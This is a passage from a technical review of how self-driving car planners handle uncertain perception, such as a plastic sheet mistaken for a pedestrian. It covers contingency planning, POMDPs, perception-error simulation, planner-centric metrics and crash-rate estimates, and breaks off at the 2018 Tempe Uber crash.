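Phiquepal and Toussaint give and test a more general version in *Control-Tree Optimization* (2023), which they extend in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026). Their planner receives a list of possible situations with probabilities, builds one branch for each, and minimizes the sum of each branch's cost times its probability. All branches must be identical until a set branching time, and each must obey its own safety limits, however unlikely its situation is.

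Suppose the two branches for the plastic sheet share their first second. The car has to slow at 1.3 m/s² or more during that second, even if the chance of a pedestrian is tiny, because if it held its speed it would be too late to stop. Suppose also that discomfort is the square of the deceleration times its duration, and that the car later regains any lost speed at 1 m/s². If the chance of a pedestrian is 10%, slowing at 0.9 m/s² in the shared second minimises expected discomfort, but that is below the safe minimum, so the car slows at 1.3 m/s². If the chance is 50%, slowing at 3.9 m/s² minimises expected discomfort. The car would then need only 4.8 m/s² to stop for a real pedestrian, compared with 7 m/s² if it had slowed at the minimum rate.

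Each uncertain obstacle may or may not be real, so each one can double the number of branches. Two obstacles can need four branches, and ten can need 1,024. On a laptop processor, Phiquepal and Toussaint's planner took 37 to 49 milliseconds with four branches, compared with 22 to 30 for a single plan, which is fast enough to replan ten times a second. It does this by optimizing the branches in parallel and adjusting them repeatedly until they match on the shared part. When several pedestrians might cross a street, only the nearest one who crosses affects where the car must stop, so four pedestrians need five branches instead of 16. In simulation, a tree with two branches provided most of the benefit.

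The branching time is a guess about when the doubt will end. In their review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that fixing this time in advance can make the car overcautious or dangerously slow to react. If the plan branches after 0.2 s, for instance, it relies on the perception system identifying the object as a person or not by then, and it may include too little braking for the case in which the object is still unidentified.

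Most recent work on contingency plans concerns what other road users will do, not what an object is. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) weights costs by the probabilities of other drivers' intentions, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) plans for road users who may be hidden from view. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a neural network to generate several possible short-term scenarios, each with several continuations, and looks for one initial path that suits them. The mathematics would be much the same for a shape that might be a person or a sheet, but the planner would need realistic probabilities for the two.

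### Planning over beliefs

Contingency plans take the probabilities as given. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, also models how future sensor data will change them. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) defines it by seven components, which for the plastic sheet would be roughly as follows:

- the states, such as "pedestrian, 50 m ahead, car at 20 m/s" and the same with "plastic sheet"
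- the actions, here keeping speed, braking gently and braking hard
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- the reward or cost of each action in each state
- the possible observations, such as a detector's output of "pedestrian" or "debris"
- the probability of each observation in each state
- a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less

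The planner never learns the true state directly. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it gives each new state *s′* the belief

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum runs over all previous states *s* and predicts where things will be. The first factor then corrects this prediction with the new observation, and the planner scales the results so they add up to 1. A sheet doesn't turn into a pedestrian, so the update for what the object is remains the same Bayes' rule as before. The states can also include one in which there is no object. A 2013 paper on mobile robots, *Combining Answer Set Programming and POMDPs for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, does this for a robot searching for a target that may not exist, and gives its sensor a fixed false positive rate.

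The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief. The best policy maximizes the expected total of future rewards, with the reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by *γ* to the power of *t*. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun, 2017) applies this objective to a car crossing traffic with unpredictable drivers.

The planner improves on a threshold because it can put a value on waiting. Suppose C_false is 20 and, as in the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 person-sized objects are pedestrians. The car can brake hard at once, or it can brake gently for 0.75 s, at a penalty of 1, and then act on the output of a detector with 10% error rates.

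| Choice | Unneeded hard stops | Pedestrians hit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Brake hard at once | 900 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Brake gently, then follow the detector | 90 | 10 | 12,800 |

If the closer view cut the error rates to 1%, the last option would carry a penalty of only 2,180. But if the penalty for an unneeded stop were 1 instead of 20, the extra look would be worthless at 10% error rates, because the car would brake whatever the output. Even after an output of "debris", the remaining 1.2% chance of a pedestrian would exceed the braking threshold.

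This example has only one decision and one observation. If the car chose among three actions and received one of two detector outputs every tenth of a second, there would be about 60 million possible sequences after one second. More generally, exact planning is impractical because the best action can depend on an ever-growing history of observations (*REBA*, 2026), so planners use approximations.

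QMDP, a common approximation, finds the best action for each state as if the state were known, then averages the results using the belief. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) notes that this overestimates the value of a belief. In effect, QMDP assumes that all doubt disappears after the next action. In the example, it would put the total cost of braking gently at 1,000 instead of 12,800, because it assumes the car will then know which objects are pedestrians. QMDP also assigns no benefit to an action whose only purpose is to get a better view. Phiquepal and Toussaint acknowledge that their branching plans share this weakness.

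Other planners sample a limited number of possible scenes from the belief and search only those. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) divides the sampled scenes among the processor's threads and searches them in parallel until its time runs out. Doubt about the scene affects its choice of the first action, but after that each scene has its own search tree. Sampling works well for common possibilities but can miss rare ones. If the chance of a pedestrian is 0.1%, 100 random samples will include no pedestrian about 90% of the time, and a planner that relied on them would have no reason to brake. The remedy is to sample dangerous possibilities more often than they occur and give each of those samples less weight to compensate.

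These methods are not yet standard in planners that learn from data. According to the survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), many such planners receive a finished description of the scene from a separate perception module. The survey suggests including uncertainty in the planner's costs and limits, so that a robot slows down or waits when uncertainty is high, and describes belief-space planning as useful for this.

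### Checking whether the doubt matters

A planner can save effort by ignoring doubts that wouldn't change what it does. If an unidentified object is on the far side of a barrier, the car needn't work out what it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, use this principle to decide when a car should consult a large vision-language model over the network. Their system, SIGMA, first makes a cautious plan with enlarged obstacles. It then samples other possible arrangements of the scene, replans for each, and calculates the average fraction by which the cost falls:

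expected planning gain = average of (cautious cost − new cost) / cautious cost

If the cautious plan has a penalty of 10, and half of the samples reduce it to 4 while the rest leave it unchanged, the average penalty falls to 7, a relative gain of 0.3. The car contacts the larger model only if the gain outweighs the penalty for the call and the delay. In simulation, this rule led to half as many unnecessary calls as calling at fixed intervals.

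SIGMA would probably not help with the plastic sheet. It samples different positions for the obstacles but assumes that all of them are worth avoiding, so every sample would still have an obstacle in the lane. The system also looks for unknown objects only among detections with low confidence scores, so it would not treat a sheet labelled "pedestrian, 0.9" as unknown. Extending the samples to include harmless objects would fix the first problem. To fix the second, the car would need some other sign that the label was doubtful, and would need it within about a second.

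Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply a similar test before triggering an emergency manoeuvre. They write that perception failures are too frequent for a car to make such a manoeuvre every time. When a monitor finds a failure, for example because the radar detects something that the camera missed, their software builds plausible alternatives to the perceived scene and estimates how likely the current plan is to be dangerous in them when it appears safe in the perceived scene. If the camera missed a car in the next street that doesn't affect the plan, the self-driving car continues without an emergency manoeuvre.

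This test raises an alarm only when an alternative scene is more dangerous than the perceived one. If the car perceives a pedestrian who isn't there, the alternative without a pedestrian is safer, so the software would raise no alarm. It also wouldn't cancel the braking that the planner had already chosen.

### Avoiding anything solid

A car can also ignore labels and avoid any occupied space in its path, which helps with objects that nobody thought to list. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) catalogued more than 300 hazardous conditions, illustrated by over 1,000 recordings, but still considers it impossible to anticipate every hazard. Ignoring labels also protects against the most dangerous misclassification, a person labelled as plastic.

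The drawback is needless braking. In the example with 1,000 objects, the car would stop for all 900 pieces of debris. This may be acceptable at 5 m/s, because a following driver has time to react and the car stops in less than 4 m once the brakes take hold. At motorway speed, with traffic close behind, stopping for every such object might cause more crashes than it prevents.

A planner that does use labels can add up the expected harm from everything the object could be. Suppose the object has a 0.5% chance of being a pedestrian, a 10% chance of being plastic around a board, and an 89.5% chance of being loose plastic, which is harmless. If hitting a pedestrian counts as 1,000 units of harm and hitting the board as 50, the expected harm of carrying on is 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 50 = 10. If an unneeded hard stop (C_false) counts as 20, the expected harm of braking hard is 0.895 × 20 = 17.9, so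 braking hard is the worse choice, though slowing gently may still be worthwhile. On an empty road, where C_false is 1, the car should brake hard for the same object.

The result depends on a 0.5% probability that the object is a pedestrian. If the detector's training data included no plastic sheeting, little evidence supports that figure. One compromise is for the planner to ignore labels at low speed or when no one is behind the car, and otherwise to let a "harmless" label prevent hard braking only when several kinds of evidence support it.

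### Worst case or expected cost

A worst-case planner chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If an unneeded stop has a penalty of 20 and killing a pedestrian has a penalty of 1,000, it brakes whether the chance of a pedestrian is 50% or one in a million. A planner that minimizes the expected penalty multiplies each outcome's penalty by its probability.

The best argument for worst-case planning is that the probabilities are least reliable when they matter most, as when two detectors make the same mistake about an unfamiliar object. Errors in the probabilities can't affect a planner that never uses them. Expected-cost planning can also choose actions that few people would accept. In the table above, it chooses to brake gently and follow the detector, which avoids 810 needless stops but hits ten pedestrians who would otherwise have been safe. That choice also depends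 on a guessed value for C_hit. If C_hit is 1,600 instead of 1,000, the expected cost of the gentle option rises to 18,800, and braking hard at once has the lower expected cost.

The case for using expected cost is that all driving involves some risk, and ignoring probabilities doesn't remove it. A worst-case planner must ignore some possibilities, or it would never pass a parked car, because a child might run out from behind it. An engineer must therefore judge in advance which possibilities are too unlikely to consider, instead of the car estimating their probabilities as it drives. The planner also needs probabilities when a hard stop could end in a fatal rear-end collision, because braking and not braking then both have a death as their worst outcome. Antonante and colleagues make a related criticism of one worst-case method, which they consider overcautious because it assumes that all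 road users will try to collide.

Phiquepal and Toussaint combine the two approaches. Their planner must be able to stop for every possible pedestrian, as in worst-case planning, but it uses probabilities to choose how gently to drive. In their simulated street with 20 pedestrians per kilometre, 5% of whom crossed, the car averaged 10.7 m/s. It averaged 7.8 m/s with a planner that treated every uncertain pedestrian as certain to cross, and 12.6 m/s with one given advance information about who would cross. The advantage over the worst-case planner was smaller when more pedestrians crossed, because the worst-case assumption was then correct more often.

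This compromise works as long as the car can delay its decision. Once the sheet is 35 m away and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, no plan keeps both options open. The safety condition then requires a hard stop however unlikely a pedestrian is, and so causes false alarms, unless someone sets a probability below which the planner can ignore a possible pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, treating another driver's intention as settled once its probability passes 95%. That threshold would be unsuitable here, because a 5% chance that the object is a person would be far too high to ignore.

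Planners that use probabilities also depend on how well the software that supplies their inputs estimates its uncertainty. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, paired the same planner with two programs that predict other road users' movements. One, HAICU, was trained on data that included the probability of each possible label, while the other used only the most basic information about each object's motion. With eight-second plans, simulated driving was safer and smoother with HAICU, scoring 0.79 out of 1 compared with 0.55. But the simulator supplied no label probabilities, so the test shows a benefit from training on them, not from using them while driving.

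When Shah and colleagues cut the reported variance of HAICU's predictions to a quarter of its original value, the car's progress along its route rose from 0.60 to 0.70, while the average time to a potential collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The margins of error were wide, but both changes make sense, because a planner leaves less room around other cars when it is given less uncertain predictions. A developer could make a car seem smoother in this way without improving its perception.

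### Delay and hysteresis

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by having the car brake only after several detections in a row, for example three. A false detection that appears in 10% of frames, independently each time, would then trigger braking in only one of every 1,000 sets of three frames. A pedestrian detected in 90% of frames would trigger it within the first three frames 73% of the time. The plastic sheet may trigger braking just as easily as a pedestrian, because its shape can cause the same mistake in every frame.

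How long a car can safely delay braking depends on how much room it has. At 20 m/s, waiting 0.2 s for two more frames uses up 4 m. If the object is 50 m away, this does no harm because the car has 0.75 s to spare. If a person steps out 35 m ahead, the car has almost no time to spare, and a delay of 0.1 s means it is still moving at about 5 m/s when it reaches them. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a one-second delay, which would make the car in this example hit a person 50 m away at 8 m/s. A fixed delay is therefore hard to justify. A safer rule would let the car wait only while it can still stop before reaching the object.

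Hysteresis uses different thresholds for starting and ending an action. Suppose the probability of a pedestrian alternates between 60% and 40% as the sheet tumbles. With a single threshold of 50%, the car would apply and release the brakes every few frames. If it starts braking above 50% and stops only below 20%, it brakes steadily. This helps when the object is a real person, because one poor frame doesn't make the car release the brakes.

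But the same rule prolongs a false alarm. If the car brakes hard for half a second and then releases the brakes, it slows only to 16.5 m/s, and the gap is still almost 16 m when the driver behind starts to react a second later. If hysteresis keeps the brakes on until the car has nearly stopped, the driver behind hits it. Raising the upper threshold would prevent some of these alarms but would also delay the response to real pedestrians.

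A planner can use several recent versions of the world model. *Kinodynamic Motion Planning for Mobile Robot Navigation across Inconsistent World Models* (2025) describes a field test in which a ground robot's plans kept changing because its successive maps were inconsistent. The proposed planner scores a route using several of these maps, so a hazard that appears in only one of them has less influence. This averaging will also underrate a real hazard that has only just appeared.

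Gentle braking is better suited to a quick response because a false alarm does little harm. The car can start slowing at 3 m/s² as soon as the probability of a pedestrian passes a low threshold, and keep the stricter test for hard braking. It then has up to 1.7 s to identify the object, compared with 0.75 s at constant speed. If the sheet still looks like a person by then, the car has to brake hard or risk hitting someone.

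## Simulated driving with perception errors added

A car that mistakes a plastic sheet for a pedestrian can brake hard if the sheet is in its lane, but may drive on as before if the sheet is beside the road. An ordinary detection score counts both mistakes equally. To measure the difference, researchers add perception errors to a driving simulator and observe what the car does. They can run the same street with and without an error, and repeat a crash as often as they like.

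### What detection scores ignore

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out that detection scores ignore how long an error lasts. A detector that misses a car in every tenth frame can get the same score as one that loses it for one second in every ten. In that second, a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 m without detecting the other car. The direction of an error also matters. If the software places a parked car half a metre too far from the lane, the self-driving car may scrape it, while the opposite error only makes the self-driving car leave extra room.

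Most objects around a car don't affect its plan at any given moment. The effect of a perception error also depends on the planner. One planner might handle false detections well and wrong labels badly, while another might do the reverse, so no score based only on the detector can suit both.

### Perception error models

A simulator knows the true position and type of every object in its world. One way to test a car there is to generate artificial camera images and lidar points and run the real perception software on them. This takes a lot of computing, and artificial sensor data is hard to make realistic. A perception error model skips the sensors. It takes the true list of objects and returns a list with the kinds of errors that real perception software makes:

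perceived scene = true scene + errors

The altered list of objects may lack an object, contain an extra one, or give an object the wrong label or position. Engineers can choose the errors by hand, or they can fit an error model to data by running a detector on labelled recordings and estimating how its errors depend on factors such as distance and object type. The planner then drives using the altered list.

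In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study with hand-made errors, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced Apollo's perception software with a model of perception errors. The simulated car had to follow another vehicle to a red light while the model made that vehicle disappear and reappear. The car avoided a collision more often as the detection rate rose, but only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap was short.

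In a second test, a pedestrian crossed the road. The model detected the pedestrian perfectly in every frame but sometimes broke the track, so Apollo treated the person as a new object. As the chance of a break approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The researchers compare this to the fatal crash in Tempe. Frequent short interruptions were fairly harmless when a vehicle was straight ahead but dangerous when someone was about to enter the car's path.

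Neither test included false objects. To simulate the plastic sheet, someone would have to add it to the virtual street and specify how often and for how long the detector labels it a pedestrian. If the recordings contain no plastic sheets, a model fitted to them provides no basis for either number.

### Learning to drive through ghosts

In *Driving Through Ghosts* (2020), Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues made an early attempt to train a planner to cope with false objects. They used behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy an expert driver. The expert, here a rule-based program, is given the true scene, while the network receives one with errors. When the network's input contains a false car ahead, the expert drives on, but it stops for a real car in the same place. If the two cars look identical to the network, its training examples contradict each other.

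To solve this, the researchers used an overhead grid of the scene with a separate layer for each type of object. An ordinary grid marks each cell as occupied or empty, but their version, Soft BEV (for "bird's-eye view"), stores the detector's confidence in each occupied cell. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.3 appears as a faint patch and one with 0.9 as a bright patch, so the network can learn that the expert usually ignores faint patches and stops for bright ones.

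The network outputs a series of points for the car to drive through. Training penalizes each point in proportion to its distance from the expert's, which favours whatever the expert did most often in similar scenes. If patches of a certain brightness were false nine times in ten, the network would learn to drive on. In the earlier calculation, however, a 10% chance of a pedestrian was well above the threshold for hard braking. Imitation alone does not penalize hitting a person more than stopping for nothing.

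Bühler and colleagues trained the network on 175,000 frames from one town in the CARLA simulator and tested it in another, with moderate traffic. At any moment there was a 10% chance that a false object would appear near the car. False objects typically lasted two or three frames and had lower confidence, on average, than real ones. The researchers compared their planner with one that used an ordinary grid and had been trained on error-free scenes. The average speeds exclude the time when the car was stopped or barely moving.

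| Planner | False objects | Average speed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid | None | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ordinary grid, every detection kept | Yes | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ordinary grid, low scores removed | Yes | 4.0 m/s | 5% |
| Confidence grid | Yes | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

With the confidence grid, the car drove as fast and smoothly as it did without false objects. But when false objects were present, only the planner that reacted to every one of them avoided collisions. The researchers caution that the collision figures have little statistical significance. All the completion rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 runs per set-up, and a 5% collision rate would then mean two collisions. The experiment supports the claim that the confidence grid restores normal speed, but it can't establish that the grid is safe.

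The planner completed 97.5% of its runs when false objects had a 5% chance of appearing, 92.5% when the chance was 10%, and 95% when it was 50%. When the researchers also shifted the confidence scores away from those used in training, it still completed 90% to 92.5%. In another test, a real lidar detector processed simulated lidar data. With a 32-beam lidar, the planner collided in 5% of runs using the confidence grid and 10% using an ordinary grid that dropped every detection scoring below 0.5. With 64 beams, it collided in 5% of runs with either grid.

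The plastic sheet would be a much harder case because it stays in view for more than three frames and the detector may be highly confident that it is a pedestrian. Bühler and colleagues exclude unfamiliar objects for which confidence no longer indicates how likely an error is. Their simulated traffic was also slow. The car did just as well with a detection range of only 18 m, which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in 0.9 seconds.

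Later learned planners have often kept the overhead view but not the explicit confidence values. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) describes several. UniAD converts images from six cameras into an overhead grid of learned features, so any doubt about an object is implicit in numbers that an engineer can't easily interpret. SimLingo uses a vision-language model to produce a driving plan from a single camera. PlanT 2.0, a research planner, receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so it has no perception errors to handle. The prediction program HAICU is closer to the original idea, because it learned from data with a probability for each label.

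### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Researchers can also run a planner twice on the same moment, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, propose a score of this kind called PKL. Their planner is a neural network that learned from 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. For each future moment, it gives a probability for every position the car might occupy. PKL adds up how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

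PKL = Σ over future moments of Σ P(position | true objects) × ln [P(position | true objects) / P(position | detected objects)]

The inner sum, taken over all positions, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, so a perfect detector scores 0 (*Object criticality for safer navigation*, 2024).

Suppose the car can be in only two places at one future moment, farther along the road or nearly stopped. Given the true objects, the planner assigns these places probabilities of 90% and 10%. A false pedestrian beside the road might change the probabilities to 85% and 15%, which gives a divergence of 0.01. A false pedestrian in the lane might change them to 10% and 90%, which gives a divergence of 1.76.

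*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with average precision and found that the two broadly agreed on which detectors were better, but diverged in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. One detector had almost the same average precision when the car was stationary (0.49) as when it was barely moving (0.51), but its PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35, probably because errors have little effect on the plan of a car that is staying still.

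Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a change in the car's path is a poor measure of harm. A long detour around a false cone may do little damage, while a small swerve can cause a collision. Their score, TIP, uses the planner's own costs and benefits, combined into a number called utility. TIP measures how much a perception error reduces the truly best action's advantage in utility over each alternative, and takes the largest reduction.

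In one of their examples, a car two metres wide drives along the middle of a road, and a cone stands safely to one side. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the way is clear and −10 if the car hits the cone. Hard braking always has a utility of −5. Driving on is therefore better than braking by 5 with the cone in its true place, but worse by 5 if the software wrongly places the cone in the car's path. The error lowers the advantage of driving on by 10, so the TIP score is −10.

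TIP can also register an error that leaves the path unchanged. Li and Yang added two false vehicles to a recorded scene, one on each side of the car. The car kept driving straight between them, so PKL was only 0.248, near the bottom of its range. But the planner's costs for being close to other objects rose sharply, and TIP, whose scale isn't comparable to PKL's, was −61.7. It seems reasonable to count this error, since a slightly different position might have made the car brake. But a passenger would have noticed nothing, so a developer who cares about actual driving might prefer PKL here.

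TIP has a clearer advantage in a case from Li and Yang's own test cars. The software falsely detected a vehicle close ahead while the car was moving slowly and braking gently. PKL was again small (0.802), because the car ended up in nearly the same place, but TIP was −115.4. The false detection made the planner brake so abruptly that the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, went from −0.7 to −76.4 m/s³. Li and Yang give about −1 m/s³ as a typical limit.

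They also asked ten drivers to judge which error was worse in 258 pairs of scenes that TIP and another score ranked differently. The drivers sided with TIP over PKL 61% of the time, and over the standard nuScenes detection score 82%. Over 15 rounds of training a detector, its nuScenes score tended to keep rising, but its PKL and TIP scores improved little after the seventh round. A developer who relied on the nuScenes score could have spent half the training on improvements that hardly affected driving.

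Both scores depend on the planner. Li and Yang simulated a car at 14 m/s that failed to detect a stationary obstacle. For a planner that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², TIP rated the miss as worst at 30 m, because the car would have hit a closer obstacle even if it had detected it. PKL rated closer misses as worse. If the planner ignores the vehicle behind, that vehicle won't affect either score. Both scores also require the true scene, so developers can use them to compare detectors, but a car can't compute them as it drives.

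### Searching for small errors that cause a crash

Average scores can hide rare combinations of errors. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for errors that look minor but make a planner crash the car. They tested two planners in five simulated situations, such as overtaking a stationary vehicle and turning left across traffic. Before the search, they fitted an error model to BEVFusion, a camera-lidar detector, and adjusted the driving software until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of errors per situation.

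The search begins by hiding one vehicle from the planner for the whole run. If that causes a crash, the software shortens the time the vehicle is hidden to roughly the minimum that still causes one. It then makes many small random changes, replacing missed detections with correct or slightly displaced ones. It keeps a change if the detection score improves and the car still crashes.

In the left turn, the search found a crash with only one missed detection among 390 and position errors averaging 6 cm, which gave a detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the crashes it found had better detection scores than 99% of BEVFusion's results on real recordings. Following a vehicle in the same lane was harder to disrupt, and the search found no crashes there with fewer than 63 missed detections.

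These errors were fairly likely under the fitted error model, but the crashes may still be rare. When the researchers added small random changes to the errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared. The crashes therefore depended on narrow combinations of errors, and nobody knows how many such combinations exist. The 100 random samples don't establish how common crashes are either, because zero crashes in 100 runs is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%.

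Sadeghi and colleagues searched only for missed and misplaced cars. The same method could add false pedestrians and look for the shortest false detection that causes a rear-end collision, but the simulation would need following drivers who react realistically. To save computing time, the researchers calculated the other vehicles' movements once and kept them fixed, so a following vehicle would drive into the braking car without reacting.

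### Estimating the risk in alternative scenes

Antonante and colleagues, whose software checks whether a perception failure endangers the current plan, also tested it in simulation. The software predicts many possible futures for the perceived scene and for a plausible alternative. Each future gets a danger score, for example from the distance and relative speed of nearby vehicles. The researchers then estimate

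risk = P(alternative scene exceeds the danger limit | perceived scene does not)

They set the limit so that nearly all futures of the perceived scene, for example 99%, fall below it. Suppose 95% of the alternative scene's futures exceed that limit. Then the risk is at least (0.99 − 0.05)/0.99, or about 95%, however the two scenes' futures are related. The software raises an alarm if it calculates with high confidence that the risk is above 90%.

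The test used 100 scenarios in the NuPlan simulator, 30 of them with false obstacles. The car crashed in 24 scenarios. With its best settings, the new method raised an alarm in 22 of these and in five of the 76 scenarios without a crash. The worst-case method, described in the paper as overcautious, raised an alarm in 23 of the 24 crash scenarios, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false. On a scale that combines missed crashes with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the new method scored 0.86, the worst-case method 0.39, and a method using ordinary collision probabilities 0.43.

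The first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the crash, with a median of 3.0 seconds. The calculation took 0.29 seconds on a desktop computer, which would take up more than a third of the 0.75 seconds the car can wait before braking for the plastic sheet. The researchers created the alternative scene by adding small random errors to the true one, so the test skipped the difficult step of working it out from conflicting sensor data.

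### From perception errors to crash rates

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate how often perception errors would cause a crash. Most errors do no harm because they happen at a harmless moment. For each kind of error, the model therefore multiplies two numbers:

crash rate = error rate × share of driving time in which that error would cause a crash

The total is the sum of the figures for misses and false alarms. To estimate the share for misses, the researchers used drone recordings of German motorways and counted how often a car was behind a braking vehicle or closing in on a slower one. Cars were in one of these situations about 31% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, 18% at 100 to 130 km/h and 12% above that. The average, weighted by how often cars drive at each speed, is 20%.

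German drivers have one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of motorway driving. To have one per million hours, a self-driving car could make at most one dangerous miss per 200,000 hours. The researchers tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings, and it made three dangerous misses lasting 17 frames in total. The estimated crash rate depends heavily on what counts as one error. Counting each frame separately gives 12.1 errors per hour and a severe crash about every 25 minutes, while counting each miss once gives a crash about every 2.3 hours. Both rates are far too high to represent a commercial car, which would have several sensors and better software.

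Oboril and colleagues left false alarms out of this calculation. They found that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h would cause a severe rear-end crash only if the driver behind was less than 20 m away, and such short gaps were too rare in the recordings to matter much. This is plausible for brief errors. In the plastic-sheet example, if the car brakes hard for one second and then holds its speed, the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and still has 9.5 m to spare. But if the error lasts 2.7 seconds, that driver hits the car at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h), which is above the researchers' 30 km/h threshold for a severe rear-end crash.

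The same formula can include long false alarms. Suppose a car brakes almost to a stop for a false pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, and someone is following too closely 5% of the time. The car would have a rear-end crash every 20,000 hours, 50 times as often as the target allows. These figures are invented, but they show that false alarms can't be dismissed just because most are harmless.

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. This may not be true in rain, because nearby vehicles throw up spray that causes false lidar detections, and the wet road also makes it harder for the driver behind to stop.

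### Current driving models and unfamiliar obstacles

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, at the University of Tübingen, built *Fail2Drive* to test whether learned planners can handle situations missing from their training. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing the road or hay bales blocking it. These additions fall into 17 types. The researchers ran each of seven learned driving models three times on every route.

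The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. The table lists results for the four strongest models and for a rule-based program, which the researchers adapted to the new situations to check that the routes were solvable.

| Driving model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
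| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Unfamiliar obstacles in the lane were especially difficult. On a combined score out of 100, the four models got between 11 and 23, even though the obstacles were large and clearly visible. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. All four models failed completely when a wall, usually one with a picture of a road on it, blocked the road. The picture may explain why the camera-based models failed, but TransFuser++ also had lidar data, and PlanT 2.0 received the true positions of objects. Better perception alone would therefore not have fixed these failures.

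The models did much better at ignoring harmless things beside their path, such as a construction site in another lane or a crowd on the sidewalk. But PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because traffic cones stand in similar places at CARLA's construction sites. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10% slower in these tests.

The animal tests are the most relevant to the plastic sheet. HiP-AD was more likely to detect animals as pedestrians if they had clearly visible, human-like legs, while the detectors often misclassified or ignored low animals such as pigs and crocodiles. Labelling a deer a pedestrian is a useful mistake because the car should stop for both, but the same reliance on an upright shape could make the car stop for plastic. Gerstenecker and colleagues included no harmless object that the car should drive through, so a model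 that braked for every sheet of plastic would lose no points. They also caution that success in CARLA does not prove that a model will work on real roads.

### Rare errors and following drivers

An error model fitted to recordings can reproduce only the kinds of failure that appear in those recordings. Sadeghi and colleagues fitted theirs to 90% of the nuScenes validation set, or about 45 minutes of driving. An error that happens once in 100 hours has less than a 1% chance of appearing in those 45 minutes. Engineers can add such an error by hand, as in the 2020 Apollo study, but they have to think of it first and guess how often it happens.

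An error model can also match the recorded errors well and still give misleading results. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) compared several error models that seemed to fit the training data about equally well, and the same planner drove noticeably differently with each. The Apollo tests suggest that small differences in how long errors last or where they occur may be enough to cause this.

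For phantom braking, the result depends just as much on the driver behind. In the NuPlan test, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. The standard form of the model has no reaction delay, so a simulated driver 20 m behind the braking car would start slowing as soon as the gap began to shrink and would probably avoid a collision. A human driver with the reaction time assumed earlier would hit the car. A false pedestrian that seems harmless in simulation could therefore cause a crash on the road.

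## Crashes and recalls traced to a wrong picture of the scene

After a crash, investigators can examine the car's recorded data and may find errors that nobody had thought to simulate. In the United States, the NTSB does this for a few serious crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can also open an investigation that leads to a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer files a formal notice reporting a safety defect and its remedy. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the notice.

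### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. An employee was behind the wheel, but the car was driving itself at about 45 mph, the same speed as the car in the plastic-sheet example. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from data the car recorded.

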